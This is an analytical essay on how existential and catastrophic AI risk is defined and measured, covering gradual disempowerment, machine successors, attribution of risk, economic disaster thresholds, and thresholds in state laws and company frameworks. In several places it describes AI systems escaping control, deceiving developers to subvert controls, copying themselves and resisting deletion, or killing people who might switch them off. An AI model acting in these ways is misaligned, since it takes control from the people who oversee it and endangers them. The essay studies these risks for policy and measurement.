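*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists three endpoints. *Human extinction* means that no living member of Homo sapiens remains. *Irreversible civilisational collapse* means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity it needs for a viable civilisation, though people may still be alive. *Permanent human disempowerment* means that humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and has no realistic way to regain it. Disempowered people could still be healthy and rich.

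The endpoints don't form a single scale from bad to worse, because they concern three different things: whether humans are alive, what their civilisation can do, and how much say they have. If a pandemic killed seven of the world's eight billion people but left the survivors free to rebuild, none of the endpoints would have occurred. One would have occurred, without any deaths, if eight billion healthy people lived under machines they could never overrule. Ranking these two cases by deaths therefore puts them in the wrong order for measuring existential harm.

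The endpoints can also overlap, so adding their probabilities can count some futures twice. If extinction has a probability of 2 per cent and permanent disempowerment 3 per cent, but in 1 per cent of futures disempowerment leads to extinction, the chance of at least one is 4 per cent.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* how humans could lose control without any AI system trying to seize it. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need human work. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't, and wages gradually disappear. A government that taxes AI profits no longer needs productive citizens, and one with automated police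 no longer needs officers willing to follow orders.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, if the state supports the unemployed out of AI profits, they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. All this can happen even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI systems outbid humans for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. This would appear in any model that includes human consumption. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose humans direct 90 per cent of an economy worth 100. After fifty years of 5 per cent annual growth, the economy is worth about 1,150 and humans direct only a tenth of it, so they have 115 instead of 90. With a constant population, this would be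 an improvement in Jones's model, where utility depends on consumption. Kulveit and colleagues would call it an enormous loss of human potential.

Who is right depends on why control matters. If it matters only as a means to living well, an AI government that looked after everyone forever would destroy little value, and its takeover would not be a catastrophe under Greaves's expected-value definition. But people who can't remove their government have to rely on it staying benevolent. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that it eventually neglects them, which would leave a future worth 5 instead of 100. Expected value then falls to 71.5, a loss of more than a quarter but still too small to meet either threshold that Greaves suggests.

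If control matters in itself, losing it is a catastrophe even under a perfectly benevolent government. But most people have never had the control this standard requires. Nobody alive in 1500 had much control over the world of today, and most people today have little influence over their own governments.

It is also unclear whose control counts. If forty executives command the world's AI systems and nobody else has any say, some humans still steer civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but they say the scale is uncalibrated and leaves open how influence is distributed among people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking several things, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. These would be useful variables in an economic model, but none has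 a threshold for disempowerment, and a high reading might reflect delegation that people could still reverse.

Permanence is even harder to establish because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a failure to recover by some date doesn't show that recovery is impossible. A forecaster whose question closes in 2100 should therefore ask whether humans will have regained control by then, and should not present the answer as a forecast about permanence. A claim of permanence needs an explanation of why humans could never regain control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state has little to fear from its citizens if it can predict unrest and doesn't need them as taxpayers or soldiers. They compare such a state to *rentier states*, which answer less to their citizens because they live on income such as oil revenue. The comparison supports the claim that states answer less to citizens they need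 less, but it doesn't show that the change is permanent, because rentier states still depend on human soldiers and officials.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind include only feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to them and organise against it, so the path may branch or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues consider this and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make them wealthier still. Their argument explains how resistance could fail, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail. Even a small chance of success matters over long periods. If humans have a constant 1 per cent chance each year of regaining control, only about 1 in 23,000 such regimes will last a thousand years. Economists would do better to treat the chance of recovery as a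 separate variable than to assume permanence in the definition.

### Machines as successors

Greaves counts the replacement of humanity as harmless only if the successors are intelligent and sentient, but she acknowledges in a footnote that this is slightly too strict. AI without feelings could replace humanity without catastrophe, she says, if it went on to create many other beings who lived well. The forum post *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* describes the opposite mistake of being too lenient, in which humanity deliberately replaces itself with machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable they are.

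An economist might be unable to tell these futures apart, because the machines could produce the same goods and the economy grow at the same rate in both. Yet one future might be as valuable as ours and the other worthless. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the machines are sentient and live as well as humans would have, and that otherwise the future is worthless. Replacement then destroys 60 per cent of expected value, so it counts as a catastrophe if the threshold is 50 per cent but not if it is 90 per cent. The classification therefore depends on a judgement about machine consciousness that economists cannot make from economic statistics.

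Counting only humans avoids the question of whether successors could carry on humanity's prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki do this for the scenarios they assess, assuming that human extinction would also end those prospects. They acknowledge that anyone who counts successors would have to define continuity and revise the classification.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that we should free our "artificial descendants" to choose what they become. The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) quotes and criticises a passage in which he gives his main reason: future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants", and natural selection favours instincts that help descendants, however strange those descendants are. Hanson has also pointed out that people don't expect to control the values of their biological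 descendants.

A reader commenting on *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on Hanson's blog, objects that calling machines "descendants" doesn't make anyone care about them. People want human descendants because of their instincts and traditions, and neither makes them want artificial ones. This is a good reply to the evolutionary argument, since what natural selection favours doesn't settle what people should value. It matters even more for a cost-benefit analysis based on what people alive now would pay. If they would pay for human grandchildren but nothing for artificial ones, the analysis leaves out the successors' welfare.

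The successors are harder to dismiss in an impartial analysis. The forum post *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* argues that replacing humans could be best on any account of what determines value. That holds for accounts that ignore who benefits. Someone who gives human lives special weight can avoid the conclusion, but then has to explain why a being's origin should matter so much.

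Some people in AI welcome successors. The Turing Award-winning computer scientist Richard Sutton told a journalist that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA", according to an article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", at which the former congressman Brad Carson protested that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Sutton and Carson might expect exactly the same future and still give different probabilities of existential catastrophe, because they might disagree about whether replacement by AI counts as one.

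The humans-only rule also has borderline cases. A commenter on Econlib (2016) doubted that people could go extinct once computers can run copies of human minds, because someone could always assemble a human genome and bring the species back, making extinction reversible. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host reportedly told his guests that theirs was the last generation that would have to think about biological reproduction, since people could upload their consciousness instead. If everybody did so, Homo sapiens would be extinct, though the uploads might insist that nobody had died. An analyst who counts only humans therefore needs to say whether uploads count as human.

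### Decline without a date

Ord describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the *decisive* view. Its standard example is a superintelligent AI that seizes the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible and kills anyone who might switch it off. On Kasirzadeh's *accumulative* view, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

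Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", named for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments struggling with crises at home fail to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

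Treating the cyberattack as the catastrophe can mislead, even though it is an event on this path with a date. Suppose society has become so fragile that any large shock would destroy it, and such shocks arrive every five years on average. Stopping this attack would delay that destruction by about five years. Years of damage that no one person caused had already removed most of the expected value before the attack began.

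*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies risks by features such as intent and the number of agents involved, describes gradual loss of control as having no single responsible agent and no single defining event. In its example, AI displaces workers until people can't afford to survive.

An economic model with a hazard rate treats the loss from a disaster as happening on a single date, with everything intact until then. Suppose instead that the future is worth 100 if humans keep control and nothing if they lose it permanently, and that each year firms and governments hand over a little more authority, cutting the chance of keeping control by a twentieth. No single year's decisions destroy more than 5 per cent of the remaining expected value, so none counts as an existential catastrophe at any threshold Greaves suggests. Together,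 they destroy more than half of the original expected value after 14 years and more than 90 per cent after 45.

The choice of threshold therefore also determines the date of the loss. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a loss dated to year 45 has 40 per cent of the present value of the same loss dated to year 14. If everyone could foresee the whole process from the start, today's expected value would already reflect it, and there would be no later drop to date.

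Extinction can pose a similar problem. If a virus made every human sterile tomorrow, the last person might die a century from now. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish losing the ability to reproduce from extinction, because medicine might still find a remedy.

They also give a formula that shows what a model omits if it includes only sudden catastrophes:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E means reaching at least one of the three endpoints. C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, which the analyst must define, and Q is the probability of avoiding every endpoint if C happens. If, for illustration, C has a probability of 5 per cent and Q is 80 per cent, the first term is 1 per cent (5 per cent × 20 per cent). If gradual disempowerment without such a catastrophe has a probability of 2 per cent, the total probability of E is 3 per cent, and a model with only the first term misses two thirds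 of the risk.

A modeller can represent accumulation by tracking society's resilience and letting the hazard depend on it. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a major shock each year. If falling resilience raises the chance that a shock is fatal from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, the yearly hazard rises from 0.02 per cent to 1 per cent, even though shocks are no more frequent.

How far resilience could fall is uncertain. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites Covid-19. The pandemic shows how quickly a disruption can spread, but the world recovered from it, so it is weak evidence for an irreversible collapse. Jedlička's complaint about one-sided feedback applies here too, though Kasirzadeh's sketch of the path allows for temporary recoveries. Kasirzadeh calls for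 simulations to test the hypothesis. Until they exist, a model can be used to explore the path but not to estimate its probability.

### AI as one cause among several

People who agree on the outcomes and their dates may still disagree about which ones to attribute to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three overlapping categories of risk. In *AI-driven* risk, an AI system's own decisions cause much of the damage. In *AI-enabled* risk, AI helps a person who intends harm. *Sociotechnical* risk comes from the way people, institutions and machines interact.

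The probabilities in the table below are invented. We assume that AI plays some part in all five scenarios and that at most one of them happens this century. The last two columns show how likely a similar outcome would be in a world without advanced AI, and how much AI adds to that probability.

| Scenario | Probability | Misaligned AI only | Misaligned AI or malicious use | Without AI | Increase due to AI |
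|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI kills everyone | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Terrorists use AI to design a virus that kills everyone | 1% | | 1% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Dictator uses obedient AI to rule the world permanently | 2% | | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Nuclear war, made likelier by faulty AI warning systems, ends in irreversible collapse | 3% | | | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Gradual delegation to AI ends in permanent disempowerment | 2% | | | 0% | 2% |
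| Total | 10% | 2% | 5% | 3.4% | 6.6% |

"AI existential risk" is 2 per cent if only misaligned AI counts, 5 per cent if malicious use counts too, and 10 per cent if any contribution from AI is enough. Without AI, existential risk would be 6.6 percentage points lower, which matches none of these totals. The difference would be smaller if AI also prevented some catastrophes, for example by speeding up vaccine development.

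Attribution rules can also lead two reports to count the same scenario. A report on AI that counts every scenario to which AI contributes gives a risk of 10 per cent. A report on nuclear war that includes the war from one of those scenarios gives 3 per cent. Adding the two gives 13 per cent, although the five scenarios total only 10. This mistake is easier to make when "risk" is used loosely. Kasirzadeh notes that the word can mean an unwanted event, the cause of one, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its cost. AI is a risk in the sense of a cause and nuclear war is a risk in the sense of an event, so a single scenario can contain both.

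The opposite error, omitting a risk, is also possible. If the AI report counts only misaligned AI and malicious use, the two reports' figures add up to 8 per cent, but neither includes gradual disempowerment.

The right rule depends on the decision. A government building fallout shelters needs the full 3 per cent risk of nuclear war, whatever starts it, but only the 0.5 percentage points that AI adds matter when it is deciding whether to ban AI from warning systems. Jones's model weighs AI's benefits against the chance that AI kills everyone, so its input should be the increase due to AI in the first two scenarios only, 2.6 percentage points.

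Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, argues that if AI helps someone design a deadly virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and if AI launches nuclear weapons, the direct hazard is the weapons. If such a virus is feasible, someone may still invent it later without AI. He concludes that governments worried about the virus should invest in public health and deter anyone from making one, whether or not they use AI.

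His advice on public health is sound, but a delay can be worth more than he suggests. Suppose AI brings the virus forward from 2060 to 2050. If people would certainly have died in 2060, AI has deprived them of ten years. If they had a 30 per cent chance of developing a defence in those ten years, AI has also deprived them of a 30 per cent chance of everything that would have followed.

Jedlička adds a case that is hard to decide under every rule in the table. The expectation of very powerful AI might cause severe conflict before anyone has built it. If one country attacked another's data centres out of fear of the AI they would soon contain, that AI would be the reason for the war even though it did not yet exist. An analyst who wants to measure the "increase due to AI" must therefore specify what the world without AI looks like, including whether people in it still expect AI to arrive.

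### Can an endpoint do without a scenario?

Some critics think that talk of extinction and existential risk hides a lack of content. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* (2023), Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, wrote that the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's warning had offered "no tangible scenario" for how AI could cause extinction. The organisation's website listed eight kinds of risk, but he couldn't see how any of them except weaponisation would kill everyone. He argued that extinction is a very specific event, and that it is up to the people who predict it to explain how it would happen.

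Benthall objects to the phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", asking what could be similarly bad to extinction. He breaks risk down into a hazard, the thing exposed to it, and how vulnerable that thing is. In an extinction scenario, the thing exposed is every human life from that date onwards. When people warn that AI will dominate humanity, something else is exposed, and calling the outcomes "similarly bad" obscures this difference.

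An outcome can be well defined even if nobody knows what will cause it. A life insurer, for example, can define death without listing every way to die. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise define their endpoints separately from the paths that lead to them.

Defining a risk as an outcome that can be observed by a fixed date works well for extinction. Once the analyst has decided whether successors and uploads count as living humans, "no living humans on 1 January 2100" is clear enough for a forecast or a variable in a model. This approach works less well for collapse, because the analyst must first specify which capacities count and how much of them must be lost. It mostly fails for permanent disempowerment, because there is no agreed measure of control and no observation by a fixed date can establish that its loss is permanent.

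Defining extinction doesn't tell us how likely it is. A life insurer can estimate death rates without considering causes because it has records of millions of deaths. Nobody has records of human extinctions, so any estimate of the probability, or of how much a safety measure would help, has to rest on an account of how extinction might happen. Cristianini is right to demand one. Kasirzadeh's scenario partly meets that demand, since it starts from manipulation and surveillance, which Cristianini doubted could lead to extinction. But it ends in a possible irreversible collapse and doesn't explain how the last survivors would die.

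Greaves's benchmark answers Benthall's question in principle, by counting an outcome as similarly bad if it destroys about as much expected value as extinction would. Applying the benchmark requires someone to assign a value to each outcome. If extinction is worth 0 and a free future 100, an analyst who values comfortable disempowerment at 5 will treat it as nearly the same as extinction, while one who values it at 80 will treat it as a much smaller loss. Until an author gives such a number, an economist can infer almost nothing from "similarly bad" about how large a loss to put in the model.

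## Setting the line for a disaster: output, deaths and damage

Economists who study disasters and lawmakers who regulate AI set numerical thresholds, such as a 15 per cent fall in output or 50 deaths, instead of using phrases like "similarly bad". People with the same statistics can then agree on whether a disaster has happened, but those statistics may measure something other than existential harm.

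### Falls in output

The best-known line comes from a 2006 paper on rare disasters by the economist Robert Barro. He argued that shares have earned so much more than safe government bonds because investors demand compensation for a small chance of disaster. To estimate that chance, he counted past disasters, defining one as a cumulative fall of at least 15 per cent in a country's real output per head. He found 60 in 35 countries during the twentieth century, a chance of about 1.7 per cent per country per year. The average fall was 29 per cent.

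In 2008 Barro and José Ursúa lowered the line to 10 per cent, counted falls in consumption as well as output, and extended the data back to 1870. The probability roughly doubled, to about 3.5 per cent a year, and the average fall shrank to 21 or 22 per cent. Combining the later study's probability with the earlier study's average fall gives an expected loss of 1 per cent a year. The expected loss is about 0.5 per cent using only the earlier study's figures and about 0.75 per cent using only the later study's.

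Barro's definition suits the study of share prices, but it doesn't work if everyone dies, because output per head is then zero divided by zero. It can also miss disasters that kill many people. Suppose a pandemic kills 10 per cent of people and leaves every machine and building intact, so each survivor has more equipment to work with. In a textbook model where capital earns a third of income, total output falls by about 7 per cent but output per head rises by nearly 4 per cent.

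Real pandemics also disrupt work. Barro, Ursúa and Joanna Weng estimated in 2020 that the influenza pandemic of 1918–20 killed about 2 per cent of the world's population and cut output per head by about 6 per cent in a typical country. A pandemic five times as deadly would probably cross the 15 per cent line, but because of the disruption rather than the deaths themselves.

Martin and Pindyck extended this approach in two papers. Their 2015 model includes several types of catastrophe, each of which arrives at random and permanently cuts consumption by some proportion. They ask what share of its consumption society would give up, every year from now on, to remove each type. The answers do not simply add up. Suppose society would give up 20 per cent to remove catastrophe A alone, and 20 per cent to remove B alone. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, the share w that it would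 give up to remove both satisfies

1/(1 − w) − 1 = [1/(1 − 0.2) − 1] + [1/(1 − 0.2) − 1] = 0.5

so w is 33.3 per cent, not 40.

Suppose that removing either catastrophe, A or B, costs 18 per cent of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But once A is gone, people expect to be richer and have less need of protection from B. They would then give up only 16.7 per cent of their remaining consumption to remove B, which is less than the cost, so society should remove one catastrophe and live with the other. A threshold that leaves A out of the analysis can therefore change the recommendation about B.

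Martin and Pindyck's 2021 paper also counts deaths, which it converts into an equivalent fall in consumption using the value of a statistical life. Suppose a pandemic kills one person in 1,000 and leaves output per head unchanged. At $10 million per statistical life, the risk costs each person $10,000, or a quarter of a year's consumption for someone who consumes $40,000 a year. On Barro's measure, the loss would be zero. Martin and Pindyck estimated that society would give up 10 per cent or more of its annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. Their method assumes that most people survive, because the value of a statistical life applies only to small risks of death.

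### Recovery as the dividing line

In his lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh, an economist and government minister, distinguishes disasters from extinction by whether humanity can recover, not by the size of the loss. Output falls and then rebounds after a disaster, but extinction leaves nobody to rebuild. Leigh borrows Ord's graph of how well humanity is doing over time, in which the area under the curve is the value of the future. A disaster lowers the curve for a time, while extinction removes all the value that would have followed. In an economic model, extinction is represented by a survival term that drops from 1 to 0. The Black Death killed about a third of Europeans, a far larger share than Covid killed anywhere, but both count as disasters under this distinction.

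Leigh accepts that a catastrophe with survivors should be classed with extinction if it permanently rules out recovery, so the distinction depends on what "recovery" means. Suppose output per head has been growing by 2 per cent a year, falls by 15 per cent, and then resumes growing at the same rate. It passes its old peak after about eight years but stays 15 per cent below its old path for ever. Martin and Pindyck's catastrophes follow this pattern, and real ones partly do too. A 2013 study by Emi Nakamura and colleagues found that about half of the typical fall in consumption was permanent.

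How Leigh's exception classifies a lasting 15 per cent loss of output depends on what recovery means. If it means regaining the old path of output, the loss falls in the same category as the death of everyone. If it means only that growth resumes, the event is an ordinary disaster. The second reading fits Leigh's examples better, since he mentions countries rebuilding after wars. It also agrees with Greaves, for whom a permanent loss of 15 per cent falls well short of either suggested threshold.

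### Lines in laws and company policies

Lawmakers have set much lower lines. California's SB 53 regulates developers of *frontier models*, AI models trained with more than a specified, very large amount of computing power. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a *catastrophic risk* as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, either to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss.

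In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The Act requires both a large harm and a listed behaviour, but the summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the harm and the three behaviours as alternatives. Under that summary, a model that escaped its developer's control without hurting anybody would meet the definition. The Act would also require the escape to carry a material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage.

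New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same line as California. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York's original bill had a stricter causal test, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), the governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the law closer to California's. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats the California definition. Neither New York nor California counts a fall in the value of shares as damage.

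Illinois followed in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315 (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definition as "virtually identical" to the other two. The Illinois law and the amended New York law both take effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act defines *systemic risk* without setting a numerical threshold for harm. The term covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The accompanying code of practice names four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control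 and harmful manipulation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that the code also considers whether a harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse.

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 directs federal agencies to assess large threats from any source. It defines two terms that other laws and policies tend to blur together. An *existential risk* is the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. A *global catastrophic risk* is the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale.

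AI companies set their own lines. The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, covered any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals", and expressly included existential risk. OpenAI announced a revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). A footnote in the revised *Preparedness Framework* sets the line for *severe harm* at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. "Thousands" is more precise than "many", but the footnote does not mention existential risk.

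This line may move again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 after its model Astra neared a critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used similar numbers and a stricter causal test. It covered large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the table gives the 2023 wording only for comparison.

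| Rule | People killed or hurt | Damage | Link to AI | Must the loss be permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property | Model materially contributes, in one incident, through a listed behaviour | No |
| EU systemic risk | No number | No number | Risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models | No, but the code considers reversibility |
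| US 2022 Act, global catastrophic risk | No number | No number | None needed | No |
| US 2022 Act, existential risk | Everyone | None | None needed | Yes, because extinction is |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Risk comes from advanced AI capabilities | No |
| Anthropic, 2023 wording | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars | AI directly causes harm that would not otherwise happen | No |

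The numbers reflect political and commercial choices more than any scientific finding. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the line at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and the Act halved that number. The rules also imply very different dollar values per death. California treats 50 deaths like $1 billion of damage, or $20 million per death. If OpenAI's line means 2,000 deaths or $200 billion, it implies $100 million per death. These values need not reflect what anyone thinks a life is worth, because the death and damage thresholds in each rule only have to trigger the same duties.

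### Three test cases

To see what these rules catch, consider three invented events.

In the first case, a frontier model acting without human supervision carries out a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property. Nobody dies, and the victims recover within a year.

In the second, terrorists release a virus that they could not have designed without expert-level help from a frontier model. It kills 10 per cent of humanity, about 800 million people, and civilisation then recovers. (Some forecasting tournaments use the same 10 per cent line.)

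In the third case, AI systems escape human control and people can never again overrule them. Nobody is hurt, people keep their property, and their incomes keep rising.

| Rule | $2 billion cyberattack | Pandemic kills 10% | Bloodless loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barro, 15% fall in output per head | No | Probably | No |
| California, New York and Illinois | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU systemic risk | Probably | Yes | Yes |
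| US 2022 Act, global catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Probably |
| US 2022 Act, existential risk | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, severe harm | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, 2023 wording | No | Yes | No |

No rule that sets a threshold in deaths, dollars or lost output covers the third event, though it is the only one of the three events that could be an existential catastrophe. Only the two rules with neither a number nor a definite endpoint cover it, or probably do. The 2022 Act's definition of "existential risk" is clear, but it doesn't cover the third event either, because everyone survives.

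The state laws come close to covering the loss of control. California's legislature listed it among the dangers that prompted SB 53, and evading control is one of the three behaviours in the definition of catastrophic risk. But the definition also requires casualties or property damage, and this event causes neither. Developers might still have to report an early stage of it. Under SB 53, a *critical safety incident* includes a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The incident need not hurt anyone, but it must show an increased risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

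Small changes to the story alter the other answers. If a human hacker directs every step of the cyberattack, the model no longer acts without meaningful oversight, and the $2 billion loss falls outside the state definitions. If the $2 billion is a fall in the victims' share prices, it does not count in California or New York. If the terrorists' virus comes from information that anyone could find in a library, the 800 million deaths do not count in any of the three states. That last exclusion makes sense for a law about the danger AI adds, but an economist cannot use the legal definition to measure the total danger.

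The words "single incident" also exclude harm spread across many separate events. If AI systems caused 1,000 unrelated accidents in a year and each killed 40 people, 40,000 people would die without any accident reaching the line. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe involves no incident. The laws exclude lawful activity of the federal government as well, so they would not cover a federal government that legally handed its powers to machines, even if people died as a result.

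*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. That is consistent with its own definition of catastrophic risk, which gives several million deaths as an example but also includes severe disruption of the global social and political order. Under the state laws, however, a risk can be existential without being catastrophic, so an analyst cannot treat an estimate of "catastrophic risk" that uses the legal definition as an upper limit on existential risk.

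### What a threshold is good for

Numerical thresholds still make sense in law because a court can count 51 casualties but cannot establish that humanity has lost most of its expected value. A developer also needs to know in advance what it must assess and report. In California, a large developer that fails to publish the required documents or report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. Under New York's amended Act, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

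These penalties apply to failures to plan and report, whether or not a catastrophe has happened. This is essential if the law is to reduce existential risk, because no court could fine anyone after extinction. Developers use the threshold to determine which dangers to look for. It can serve that purpose without resembling an existential catastrophe, as long as a search for the smaller harm would also uncover the larger one.

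Insurers also need a line they can observe. An insurer could offer a policy that pays when a cyberattack destroys more than $1 billion of property, because both sides can verify the loss and a large insurer can survive paying it. Extinction would be impossible to insure, because no one would be left to pay or make a claim. The pandemic in the second test case would also be impossible to insure, although it would be as easy to verify as the cyberattack loss. Life cover of $250,000 for each of 800 million victims would come to $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

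However, SB 53's numbers are less precise than they look, because the law sets the size of the harm but not its probability. Two developers who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of 60 deaths is "material". The causal test is also open to dispute, because the law doesn't quantify "materially contribute" either.

Inflation may also erode the threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer. This requirement does not include the definition of catastrophic risk. With inflation at 3 per cent, a fixed $1 billion threshold would lose half its real value in about 23 years, so the law would gradually cover smaller harms.

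Legal terms can cause further confusion when they are used outside the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes the term "systemic risk" from the EU but defines it using the phrase "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", which combines California's wording with OpenAI's own. Anyone comparing its estimate of systemic risk with another company's would first need to check that both used the same threshold for deaths.

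### When a smaller disaster can stand in for an existential one

Whatever reduces smaller disasters may not also reduce existential risk, so they are an uncertain proxy for human extinction, which has no past cases to count. Doctors often rely on a similar proxy when they judge a drug by its effect on something they can measure quickly, such as blood pressure, instead of waiting to see who dies. This can lead them to prescribe harmful drugs. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them, until a trial that began in the late 1980s found that the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

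A smaller disaster that predicts a larger one is therefore a useful proxy only if policies that reduce the smaller one also reduce the larger one, by an amount the analyst can estimate. In the previous section's example of Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, civilisation-scale catastrophes had a probability of 5 per cent and contributed 1 percentage point of the 3 per cent existential risk. Gradual disempowerment contributed the other 2 points. A policy that halves the probability of the catastrophes cuts existential risk from 3 to 2.5 per cent, a fall of only a sixth.

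A useful policy can also leave the measure unchanged. Suppose a refuge with stores of food and seed halves the chance that survivors of a catastrophe fail to recover. Existential risk again falls from 3 to 2.5 per cent, but the probability of the catastrophe stays at 5 per cent, so the refuge appears to have no benefit.

Another approach is to extrapolate from the frequency of smaller disasters. Suppose that events killing more than 50 people happen once a year, and that events with ten times as many deaths are a tenth as frequent. Extending that pattern to eight billion deaths gives one extinction every 160 million years. If frequency instead falls with the square root of the number of deaths, the result is one about every 13,000 years. A modest difference in the assumed pattern therefore changes the estimate by a factor of more than 12,000, and there are no events in the data near the top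 of the range to test which pattern holds there. A pattern fitted to accidents also would not apply to an AI that deliberately hunted down survivors.

A smaller disaster is a better proxy for a larger one when both have the same causes. Leigh treats the probability of extinction as rising with dangerous capabilities and falling with defences. A laboratory leak that kills 100 people and an engineered pandemic that kills billions both become more likely as dangerous biological capabilities spread, and better disease surveillance helps against both. Deaths from smaller outbreaks are therefore informative about the risk of a catastrophic pandemic, but would be much less informative about the risk of permanent dictatorship, which can arise without any outbreak, accident or attack.

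Even when the two risks share causes, they can move in opposite directions, because people learn to prepare after disasters. A small pandemic may reduce the chance of a worse one if governments respond by stockpiling vaccines. Experience suggests this effect is unreliable. The Australian Treasury's lecture lists SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika as warning shots, yet many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment or testing capacity when Covid arrived. Analysts should therefore check how governments responded before assuming that a run of small disasters makes a large one more or less likely.

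The behaviours in the state laws are probably a better guide to existential risk from AI than the harm figures. If a hacker uses an obedient model to destroy $2 billion of property, that shows AI can do great damage, but it is little evidence of whether humans might lose control of it. A model that escapes its developer, copies itself to other computers and resists deletion is much stronger evidence of that danger, even if it does only $10 of damage. An economist who wants a proxy for loss of control should count such escapes and separately estimate how likely one is to become permanent.

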